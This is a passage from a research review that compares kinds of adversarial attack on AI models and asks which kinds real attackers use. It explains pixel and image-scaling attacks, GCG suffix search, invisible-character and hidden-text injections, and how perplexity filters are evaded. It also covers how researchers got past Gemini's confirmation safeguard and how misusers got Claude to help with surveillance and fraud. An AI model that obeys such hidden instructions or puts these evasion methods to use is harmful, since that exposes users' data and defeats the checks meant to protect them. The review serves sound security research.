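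| Where Han and colleagues used the altered picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The model it was built on | 91.9% |
| Closely related models | 81.2–93.5% |
| Models from other families | 4.5–23.8% |
| The original model, after JPEG compression | 75.2% |
| The original model, after a slight blur | 82.5% |
| The original model, after strong added noise | 45.7% |

The strong noise also reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%. Compression is a weaker obstacle if the attacker expects it. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), an attack that also steers agents' choices succeeded 22.6% of the time after compression, but 41.3% when the attacker's search had accounted for compression. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that misrecognition attacks can also survive recapture, as screenshots of their images still misled reverse image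 search.

An attack's success in one set-up is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) presents Chameleon, which used one altered image on a home page to send an agent to a promotional site. Han and colleagues adapted Chameleon to their own task and counted only clicks that the browser carried out. In that test, Chameleon succeeded less than 20% of the time, and at most 12.5% when the page's layout or contents had changed.

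### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Many systems shrink a large picture before giving it to a model. The user may therefore see a harmless photograph while the model receives a smaller version in which a written instruction appears. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several commercial products.

Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture but leaves fifteen-sixteenths of the large one unchanged. Other programs combine several pixels into one but give some more weight, so the attacker concentrates the changes on those.

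In one demonstration reported by Trail of Bits, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image to Google's Gemini command-line tool, and text hidden in the image made the tool email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool was configured to approve such actions without user confirmation. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Trail of Bits does not report success rates.

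The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters but has to work out how the system shrinks images. Trail of Bits did this by sending test patterns. This attack depends on resizing, which can weaken a pixel attack.

The attacker changes pixels, but this is still a hidden-channel input because the model receives an instruction in ordinary language. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the smaller picture, which would reveal the instruction. A simpler version uses writing too faint for people to notice. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier cases involving screenshots read by the Comet browser and low-contrast text in medical images.

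### Words and pixels on the same models

Few experiments compare readable text and pixel changes on the same models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) did so in *Red Teaming GPT-4V* with 1,445 harmful requests, testing FigStep alongside two pixel attacks built on MiniGPT-4.

| Model | Plain request | Typeset request (FigStep) | Pixel attack (VisualAdv) | Pixel attack (ImageHijacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
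| MiniGPT-4 | 9.7% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9% | 25.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 34.9% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With white-box access, the pixel attacks did about as well as readable text. On the other open models, they barely improved on asking directly, and sometimes did worse. The comparison somewhat favours FigStep because it moves the harmful request into the picture, whereas the pixel attacks left it in the typed prompt, where the model could recognise it.

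A 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues gave the opposite result. Agents clicked on the attacker's item 4.8% to 9.6% of the time when an instruction was inserted into page text such as a product name, compared with 85.4% to 96.2% for the altered picture. But the instruction followed a fixed template originally designed to steal data from forms, while the team tuned the picture to each model. The agents also received the instruction as page text, so the experiment didn't test words in an image.

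Neither experiment put equal effort into both kinds of attack, and neither included a leading model from 2026. Other studies suggest that the access an attacker needs matters more than the reported success rates. The pop-ups of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues and the altered pictures of Han and colleagues both succeeded about 92% of the time, but the pop-up attacker needed to know how the defence worked and to see feedback from the defence or the agent, while the picture attacker needed the model's parameters. Readable text is probably the better way to issue a command to an agent whose model is secret.

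Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues also tested pixel changes on screenshots of news articles, trying to make models identify the person in the photograph as Elon Musk. Changing pixels only in the photograph failed on every model, apparently because the models read the article. When the team changed pixels across the entire screenshot, including the text, results varied by article. For a report of a drug arrest, only Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk every time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone. For an article whose headline named someone else, five of six models named Musk every time. The attack failed again when the prompt directed the model back to the text by asking what the article said about the person.

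## In text, how do fluent attacks compare with gibberish and hidden characters?

Readable text has generally worked better than gibberish against recent closed models. Gibberish is still effective on open models, where the attacker has the parameters. A simple filter stops gibberish only if the attacker hasn't planned for the filter. Hiding text keeps people from noticing an instruction, but the model still has to read and follow it.

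### Why text has no tiny changes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has 32,000 entries. An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness in an image by one level out of 255, but text has no equally small change. To change the word "door", the attacker has to use a different token, and a reader can see the new word.

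Attacks on text have no perturbation budget like the one used for images. An attacker can limit the number of changed words or try to keep the meaning, but every change is either visible or uses characters that the screen doesn't show.

### Fluent attacks

Fluent attacks use ordinary language and rely on its meaning. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character in a story. Persuasion gives the model reasons to help, such as a claim of authority or an urgent need. False context makes the request look like part of legitimate work, such as running a safety test or handling an unpaid bill. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and builds over several messages to one the model would have refused at the start.

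People wrote the early fluent attacks by hand, and language models now write many of them. In PAIR, one model proposes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model uses the score to revise the prompt. A later method, TAP, generates several revisions of each promising prompt, drops the weakest and repeats. Neither method needs access to the target's parameters.

Results vary widely between methods. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results on the smallest version of Llama 2. Among fluent attacks, prompts written with persuasion techniques succeeded 92% of the time and TAP 4%, compared with 54% for the best-known gibberish attack. The figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a poor result for one fluent method is little evidence about the others.

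### Searching for tokens

The best-known gibberish attack is GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which dates from 2023. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A model that has begun this way often goes on to answer. The search minimises this loss:

loss(x) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | request, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

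Here x is the suffix and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the phrase. If the phrase has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the loss is −log(0.05), or about 3.0. A suffix that raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.3.

Each round has three steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most at each position.
2. Run the model on a batch of those replacements, because the estimate is unreliable for a change as large as a whole token.
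3. Keep the best replacement.

Nothing in the loss rewards readable text, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments and symbols.

The gradient seems to help less in text than in images. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared ordinary GCG with a version that picked its replacements at random instead of using the gradient. On two groups of agent tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the ordinary one about 25%.

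Researchers have published more than 30 successors to GCG, and AI agents can now improve on them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents read the code and results of earlier methods, wrote new search algorithms, mostly by recombining existing ideas, and tested them. They targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best algorithm got up to 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. All of these attacks needed access to the model's parameters.

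### Hidden text

White text on a white background is one way to hide an instruction. Lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", change the tokens without visibly changing the word, which can mislead a classifier. Other characters take up no space on the screen.

Invisible characters can encode a message. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, used two such encodings to hide short instructions in trivia questions, then tested whether five models gave the visible question's answer or the hidden one. With no tools and no hint, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, which let them write a program to decode the characters, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the system prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

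The high figures show only that models can decode such text when prompted, and an attacker who can only edit a web page has no control over the system prompt. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in one code and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the second code.

Invisible characters can also affect a model without spelling out any words. Gao and colleagues used variation selectors, which normally change how the preceding symbol looks, for example by turning a plain tick into a coloured emoji. After an ordinary letter they are invisible, but the model still receives them as tokens. The team tried random changes to a string of these characters and kept those that made a harmful answer more likely. On 50 harmful questions, the strings succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on three open models and 80% on a fourth, Llama 3.1.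 Untuned strings succeeded 0% to 28% of the time.

Invisible characters are the closest that text comes to an imperceptible perturbation, but the change is small only on the screen. In the attack by Gao and colleagues, each question carried about a thousand of these characters, and the models split most of them into three or four tokens each. A program that counts characters would easily detect them. Invisibility is of little use in a jailbreak, because a reviewer would still see the harmful question. It would help more in a prompt injection, where Gao and colleagues report that the method also works.

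### Instructions the user can't follow

An attacker can also hide text in what the assistant tells the user. SafeBreach, a security company, describes in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) how its researcher Or Yair sent an Android phone messages containing instructions for Google's assistant Gemini. When the user asked Gemini to read their notifications, the instructions entered the conversation.

Google had blocked an earlier trick, in which a message told Gemini to open a smart window as soon as the user said "yes" or "thanks". By trial and error, Yair worked out that the safeguard probably checked whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question. The new messages therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't understand. In one version, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A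 user who said "yes" to the English question also authorised opening the window. Another version put the question about the window in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but didn't read aloud, so a driver would hear only a harmless question.

SafeBreach published demonstrations but no success rates. It reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this route existed only on Android and that there is no evidence that anyone used it outside research.

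Encryption can hide an instruction from software as well as from people. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes an attack in which the assistant decrypts the instruction with its own coding tool after the text has passed the first security checks. When a user asked xAI's assistant Grok to summarise a web page, the attack could give the attacker the user's name, approximate location and conversation history. In August 2026 xAI had not acted on a report from June. A reader might notice the encrypted text but would see only meaningless characters. It still counts as a hidden-channel input because it contains ordinary language that anyone could read once it was decrypted.

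### Measuring gibberish

Gibberish is easier for a program to recognise than a persuasive story, because its words rarely occur next to each other in ordinary writing. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and perplexity is a kind of average of the inverses of those probabilities. A perplexity of 30 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 30 equally likely words.

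The simplest version looks only at pairs of neighbouring words. For n pairs with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose that in a large collection of text, "the" follows "open" 20% of the time and "door" follows "the" 0.5% of the time. The perplexity of "open the door" is √(5 × 200), or about 32. If "violin" follows "open" one time in 100,000, and "seventeen" follows "violin" equally rarely, the perplexity of "open violin seventeen" is 100,000.

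A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity exceeds a set limit. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built one by counting pairs of tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The filter checks every run of eight tokens, and its limit of 38,276 admits 99.9% of normal text.

That limit is generous. If an eight-token passage has six pairs as ordinary as those in "open the door" and one with a probability of one in 100,000, its perplexity is only 100. An unusual name or a typo therefore won't cause a rejection. Other languages are a bigger problem, because the collection is officially English. When the team translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 29% of the German versions and 69% of the Finnish ones, but only 0.3% of the English originals. It would presumably reject many ordinary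 messages in those languages too.

### What the filter stops

Using the same 300 requests, Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, first as published and then adapted to pass the filter. An adapted attack keeps a change to its text only if the result still passes.

| Attack | What it produces | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
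| Random search (PRS) | Gibberish inside a hand-written template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Gibberish | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Readable text, varied and recombined | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Readable rewrites of the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Text built from likely next tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all unadapted gibberish, but random search lost only 7 percentage points on average when adapted to it. On the smallest Llama 2 model, adapting the attack cut the median perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the filter's limit. The adapted example in the paper consists mostly of common English words, but a person couldn't make sense of it.

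A stricter filter that admits only 95% of normal text would work better, since random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate against it on that model. But rejecting one normal passage in 20 would annoy many users. When the team calculated perplexity with Llama 2 itself instead of with pair counts, the adapted attack succeeded just as often, at 62% of 50 requests, but needed about four and a half times as much computation.

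Boreiko and colleagues conclude that gibberish beats fluent attacks even when both have to pass the same filter. Their results support this for the versions they tested, but probably understate how well fluent attacks work in general. The best attack uses a readable template, so gibberish alone didn't produce the 82%. PAIR's prompts came from Mixtral, an open model from 2023, and newer models write far better. The ten target models were also small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and all came from 2023 or 2024.

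### Do the strings work on closed models?

Reported success in transferring attacks to closed models depends heavily on the target's age. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix built on a small open model succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SlotGCG* (2026) searches for better tokens and better positions for them in the prompt. It reports transfer rates to closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that match or exceed those originally published for GCG.

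*SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from three open models and used its output against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It concludes that the strings share a common structure rather than each fitting a single request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial explanation, finding that suffixes were more likely to transfer if they pushed a model's internal activity further from the direction associated with refusal. This shift helped predict transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen but had no significant effect on transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

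Gibberish sometimes transfers between models better than fluent text. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), gibberish GCG strings built for another model succeeded 17% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 9.5% for fluent TAP prompts. But an attacker rarely needs to transfer a TAP prompt, because TAP can run directly against a closed model.

### A direct comparison on agents

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG and TAP on agents that handled email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. The attacker placed an instruction in something the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the unwanted action. They tested 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

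On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had access to the model's parameters. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per run on a single task, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG.

GPT-5 resisted both attacks much better. TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time at best, although over repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations. GCG strings built on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time.

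The team then took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models.

| Target | Attack success rate of transferred GCG strings |
|---|---|
| Larger Qwen models | 22–36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9–7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |

The team built the strings on only one model, and using several together might have helped them transfer to other models. Hofer and colleagues note that earlier adaptive tests of twelve published defences also found gradient-based search to be the least effective method for prompt injection.

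Fluent attacks also work better when a stronger model writes them. When GPT-5 wrote the prompts for TAP, a single injection meant to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.7% when GPT-5-mini wrote them. This is a good reason not to treat the 13% for PAIR as a limit on what fluent attacks can do.

### Training a model to write attacks

An attacker can also train a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works. This fails if no injection ever works, because the model then has no reward to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they trained directly against two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, and got no successful attacks against either.

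They solved it by training a small open model against progressively harder targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. At each stage, the attacker already succeeded often enough to learn. The first target mattered a lot. When training started with GPT-4o-mini instead, the attacker's success rate on Luna within ten tries was only 1.4%.

After training, the attacker wrote ten prompts for each of 560 test cases. At least one prompt worked in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. A single prompt worked 69.6% of the time on Luna and 18.3% on Terra. Without further training, the attacker also succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases on the newer GPT-6-Luna. A trained attacker can therefore transfer between closed models far better than the GCG strings did, although the two studies used different tests.

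Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, handled the lack of successes differently, using a second model to pick which of two failed suffixes seemed closer to working and rewarding that one. Their small attacker model wrote suffixes to go after a plain instruction, with up to 260 tries per case. It succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best of six fixed templates, which didn't get the extra tries.

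Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's attack and *Claudini* both targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's attack succeeded 22% of the time, and *Claudini* reached 100%. But *Claudini* used the model's parameters and only had to make the model print one particular word, while the other attack had to make an agent use its tools to carry out a specific action.

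### Fluent text isn't always plausible

Many of the fluent prompts that Hofer and colleagues found on Qwen3-4B claimed to be urgent orders from an administrator. This kind of attack is neither human-plausible nor machine-only, because anyone who found such an order in a calendar entry would understand it, but few would consider it ordinary.

Obvious orders mostly failed on GPT-5, and the injections that worked looked like normal contents of the document. One bill included payment instructions with the attacker's account number. GPT-5 used them while helping the user with the bill, though it questioned the account number and asked for confirmation. In another case, a calendar entry said that the user's task couldn't go ahead until the agent had deleted a certain file. The bill is clearly human-plausible, because a person paying it might well send the money to the same account. Better resistance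 to obvious orders may therefore push attackers towards text that also fools people.

Gibberish attacks often contain readable text too. In Hofer and colleagues' GCG attacks, the attacker's instruction stayed in plain English, with gibberish on both sides. The plain instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time on the workplace chat tasks and 20% on the banking tasks, but almost never on the email and travel tasks. The gibberish was essential for the email and travel tasks but only helpful for the other two, so the same method can produce inputs of different classes.

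Perplexity doesn't show whether a person could understand an input. The suffixes that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to their filter use common pairs of words but are still meaningless to a reader. For trained attackers, the attack method gives even less indication of whether the prompts will be readable. The reward that Yin and colleagues used depends only on whether the attack works, so it favors neither readable prompts nor strange ones.

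## Which kind do real attackers use?

The attackers that Anthropic caught in late 2025 and 2026 mostly used plain language. They gave a model a false reason for a request, asked it to play a role, or split a harmful task into pieces that looked harmless. Other attackers have used machine-only inputs by hiding instructions in emails. Researchers looked for criminals who use gradient-based attacks and found no confirmed case, but an investigator could easily miss one.

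### Harm, attempts and demonstrations

The best evidence about real attackers comes from cases of harm, in which someone attacked an AI system and got what they wanted. Attempts are weaker evidence, because a defender who finds a malicious input in circulation may not know whether it ever worked. Demonstrations by researchers show only what an attacker could do. The television report that set off viewers' Echo speakers fits none of these categories, because the devices responded but nobody was attacking them.

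Published lists of "real-world" attacks often mix malicious attacks with researchers' demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, occasionally against working products, and that it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out. It also notes that some attacks wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.

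By this standard, many of the attacks on commercial products described so far are demonstrations. Chen and colleagues' echoing recordings worked on services that Microsoft and Mistral sell, and SafeBreach's messages worked on Google's assistant, but in both cases the attackers were researchers.

### The case against gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning, and that security staff therefore give little priority to the attacks researchers study. The team included people from Meta and the security company Norton.

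Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small part of the rest and found decades-old tricks. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the team examined 100 pages, and they list cropping, masking and stretching a logo among the tricks.

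The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries is a poor way to measure an attack's cost, because it ignores people's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

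Real attackers may find it difficult to use a gradient search against a system like Facebook's spam detector. The detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected it.

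More recent papers repeat the conclusion without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that looks for intruders in network traffic. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It adds that outsiders don't have the model's parameters and can't freely query it.

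Attackers can still produce machine-only inputs without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Hofer and colleagues' random version of GCG did at least as well as the ordinary one on their agent tasks, and its suffixes were still gibberish. Attackers can also hide text from human readers by making it white on a white page, which requires no search.

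The phishing pages also don't fit the "human-plausible" category neatly. A visitor who sees a stretched logo recognises the bank, while the detector may not. The logo looks plausible, but the visitor can't tell from looking at it how it affects the detector. The pages are good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they use inputs that people and machines understand in the same way.

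### What Microsoft's testers found

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The team points out that gradient-based methods need computation and access to the model, and that the model is only one part of a product, so an attacker can often combine weaknesses in several parts.

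In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on a picture. In another, the team wrote all the prompts by hand. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private data.

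These are demonstrations, even though professionals carried them out on real products. The team advises testers to try simple techniques first, so it's unsurprising that many of its successes come from simple techniques. It also doesn't publish success rates for the two approaches on the same products.

Its observation about online forums is closer to evidence about attackers. Handwritten jailbreaks circulate there much more widely than gibberish suffixes, despite the attention researchers have given to GCG. But forums favour text that people can understand and adapt when it stops working. Someone with a valuable suffix would also have good reason not to post it.

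### How attackers get help from Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, the attackers were users who wanted help from the company's model, Claude. Several of the attackers went on to steal data or spy on people.

| Who | What they told or asked Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
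| Group in northern Yemen developing guided weapons | Hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| Iranian malware developer | Presented parts of the malware as ordinary web development | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but safeguards were less consistent on the parts |
| Chinese developer of an anti-torpedo weapon | Claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry | Claude helped write a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
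| Local Chinese state security bureau | Asked Claude to play an intelligence analyst | Claude produced daily briefings on dissidents |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Renamed a political test for radio staff in neutral terms after Claude questioned it | The test stayed in use |
| Chinese company running fake dating apps | Gave Claude what looked like instructions for a companion chatbot | Claude stayed in character in nearly all the sampled conversations |

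These inputs are human-plausible, so a reviewer who read a single message or session might have found nothing wrong. In the dating case, the fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who didn't know that most of their matches were software.

Some attackers hardly needed to trick the model. Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units when they openly asked for profiles of people or for propaganda, but it helped with many of their surveillance tools. The developer of a platform for virus researchers got around refusals by using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would reject. Switching models is easier than designing a jailbreak, and it leaves Anthropic no harmful prompt to study.

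A few attackers did optimise their inputs. Anthropic describes an AI lab that wanted Claude's private reasoning as training material for its own model. The lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal that reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The lab could run this systematic search against a closed model because it needed only the model's answers. Anthropic doesn't mention gibberish in this case, and its example from another campaign is an ordinary-language request for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages.

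A Russian espionage group automated a similar search against security software. Its AI agents checked whether the software recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the software used machine learning, but the malware study had suggested that an attacker might use similar trial and error without gradients.

Anthropic has evidence only about attackers it caught using Claude. The company notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to attempts to copy its models since early 2025, and that Google has published on the same problem. These reports suggest that extraction campaigns aren't limited to Claude, but they give little indication of how common pretexts and role-play are on other companies' models.

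### Prompt injection that caused harm

Anthropic reports that several attackers have also used prompt injection against other people's AI systems to steal API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid AI service. The victims ran services based on LiteLLM, software that passes requests to models from different companies.

In the clearest case, a Russian-speaking criminal placed instructions in an AI company's automated test environment. The environment exposed the credentials it held, including keys for several providers' models. The attacker used the stolen keys to continue the attack and go after other targets. A later campaign from the same infrastructure used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

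These attacks did real harm, so prompt injection is no longer only a research subject. But Anthropic doesn't give the wording of the instructions or say whether anyone could have seen them, so the cases can't be counted as either human-plausible or machine-only. An automated environment may have had nobody watching it, in which case the attacker had no reason to hide the text or make it look ordinary.

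### When the voice is meant for a person

Fraud with cloned voices often targets a person, so it is not strong evidence that real attackers prefer natural speech when they attack AI systems. If a clerk pays an invoice after hearing what sounds like the director, the criminal has used AI to deceive the clerk, and no AI system has erred.

Bullwinkel and colleagues demonstrated how one scam can deceive both a language model and a person. They used a human-plausible jailbreak on the model, falsely assuring it that no user would come to harm, and described to it ways of persuading people. They then connected the model to speech recognition and speech synthesis software so that it could talk with a victim.

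Real attackers also use voices to target people. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters phoned employees to trick them into giving access to their companies' systems, though Anthropic doesn't report that these callers cloned anyone's voice. An Iranian propagandist cloned the voices of three Iranian writers.

Losses from voice fraud therefore can't be counted as losses from attacks on AI. To measure those, a total would have to separate payments that a person approved from cases in which a machine, such as a bank's voice identification system, accepted the voice. A criminal who attacks such a system with a cloned voice must fool the machine and perhaps a member of staff as well, as in the study by Travers and colleagues.

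### Hidden text in real use

Hidden text predates chatbots. Website owners used white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago to influence search engines, as Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. The same trick has now appeared in a US court filing. In 2025, academics were also found to have hidden prompts in their papers for AI systems that might review them.

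Criminals also hide instructions to AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message targeted both the recipient and an AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or a stolen password. If the recipient overlooked the message, the hidden instructions could make an AI assistant present it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

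The email that Barracuda examined looked trustworthy to software too. It came from a public-sector domain, had the same address as sender and recipient, and carried a spam score that marked it as trusted. Its encrypted attachment was harder for security tools to inspect. The attackers combined a human-plausible lure, a hidden-channel input and ordinary ways of avoiding filters.

Mascellino lists other examples that Barracuda describes as real:

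- An invoice email contained a hidden block telling the assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details.
- A CV contained hidden text telling a recruitment tool to score the applicant 10 out of 10.
- Altered web documentation could make a coding assistant insert a line that steals passwords into a login program.

Most of the evidence is of attempted attacks. Barracuda didn't disclose how widespread the campaign was, and the published account includes no confirmed payment or theft resulting from the hidden text. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of a scammer who hides instructions in an email that an assistant will summarise. By October 2026, a security company had found such emails in circulation. Underhill (2026) also reports, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing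 tools to attack agents this way.

These cases show that attackers don't use only inputs that seem ordinary to people. The part of the phishing email that makes the attack work is machine-only, because the recipient can't see it. But the cases don't contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, whose claim is about gradients. A person can write a hidden instruction in a minute, without access to any model, and use the same text against several assistants.

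Hiding the text keeps an employee from questioning an instruction to change a supplier's bank details, and the criminal doesn't have to tune the text to a particular model. That probably explains why criminals have adopted hidden text but, as far as the public evidence shows, not imperceptible perturbations.

### Would anyone notice the others?

An attack that people can't perceive is also less likely to appear in a report. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 800 are human-plausible and 200 are machine-only. If investigators recognise 40% of the human-plausible attacks and 1% of the machine-only ones, they'll record 320 and 2 respectively. Machine-only attacks would then make up 0.6% of recorded attacks, even though they were 20% of all attacks.

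These rates are invented, and the problem is more serious for some machine-only inputs than for others. A gibberish suffix stands out in a company's text logs, even to someone who has never heard of GCG. A program can search for invisible characters and white text if somebody thinks to run it. A small change to pixels or sound is much harder to find. If gibberish were common in attacks on chatbots, companies would probably have noticed, but they could easily have missed altered images.

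The evidence may also be missing by the time anyone looks. A company that keeps only the transcript of a recording can't find an attack like AudioHijack, in which nobody speaks the instruction. The transcript would show an ordinary meeting followed by strange behaviour from the assistant. The platform for virus researchers sent its requests through a service that didn't retain them, so Anthropic couldn't see their content.

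The sample of phishing pages was likely to miss the strongest attacks, because experts examined pages that left the detector uncertain. An attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless wouldn't have been among them. The sample could still have included attacks that stop as soon as they cross the detector's threshold.

Companies also choose which attacks to disclose, and it's hard to tell which way this biases the evidence. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, and a criminal's use of a gradient-based jailbreak would be both, so the company would have had good reason to publish such a case if it had recognised one. But companies don't want to teach attackers which methods work, and Anthropic published only a small sample of the techniques that labs used to extract Claude's reasoning.

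There are also good reasons to think gradient attacks are truly rare. Pretexts often work, the parameters of the leading closed models are secret, and systems such as Facebook's give attackers little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote a comment that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without an obvious signature is expensive, even though the optimisation itself isn't.

That obstacle may be shrinking. The agents in *Claudini* wrote new search algorithms for attacking language models, and Anthropic describes individuals who used AI to build tools that would previously have needed a team. Evidence from 2022 about what criminals found too expensive may not hold in 2026.

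### Evidence that could settle it

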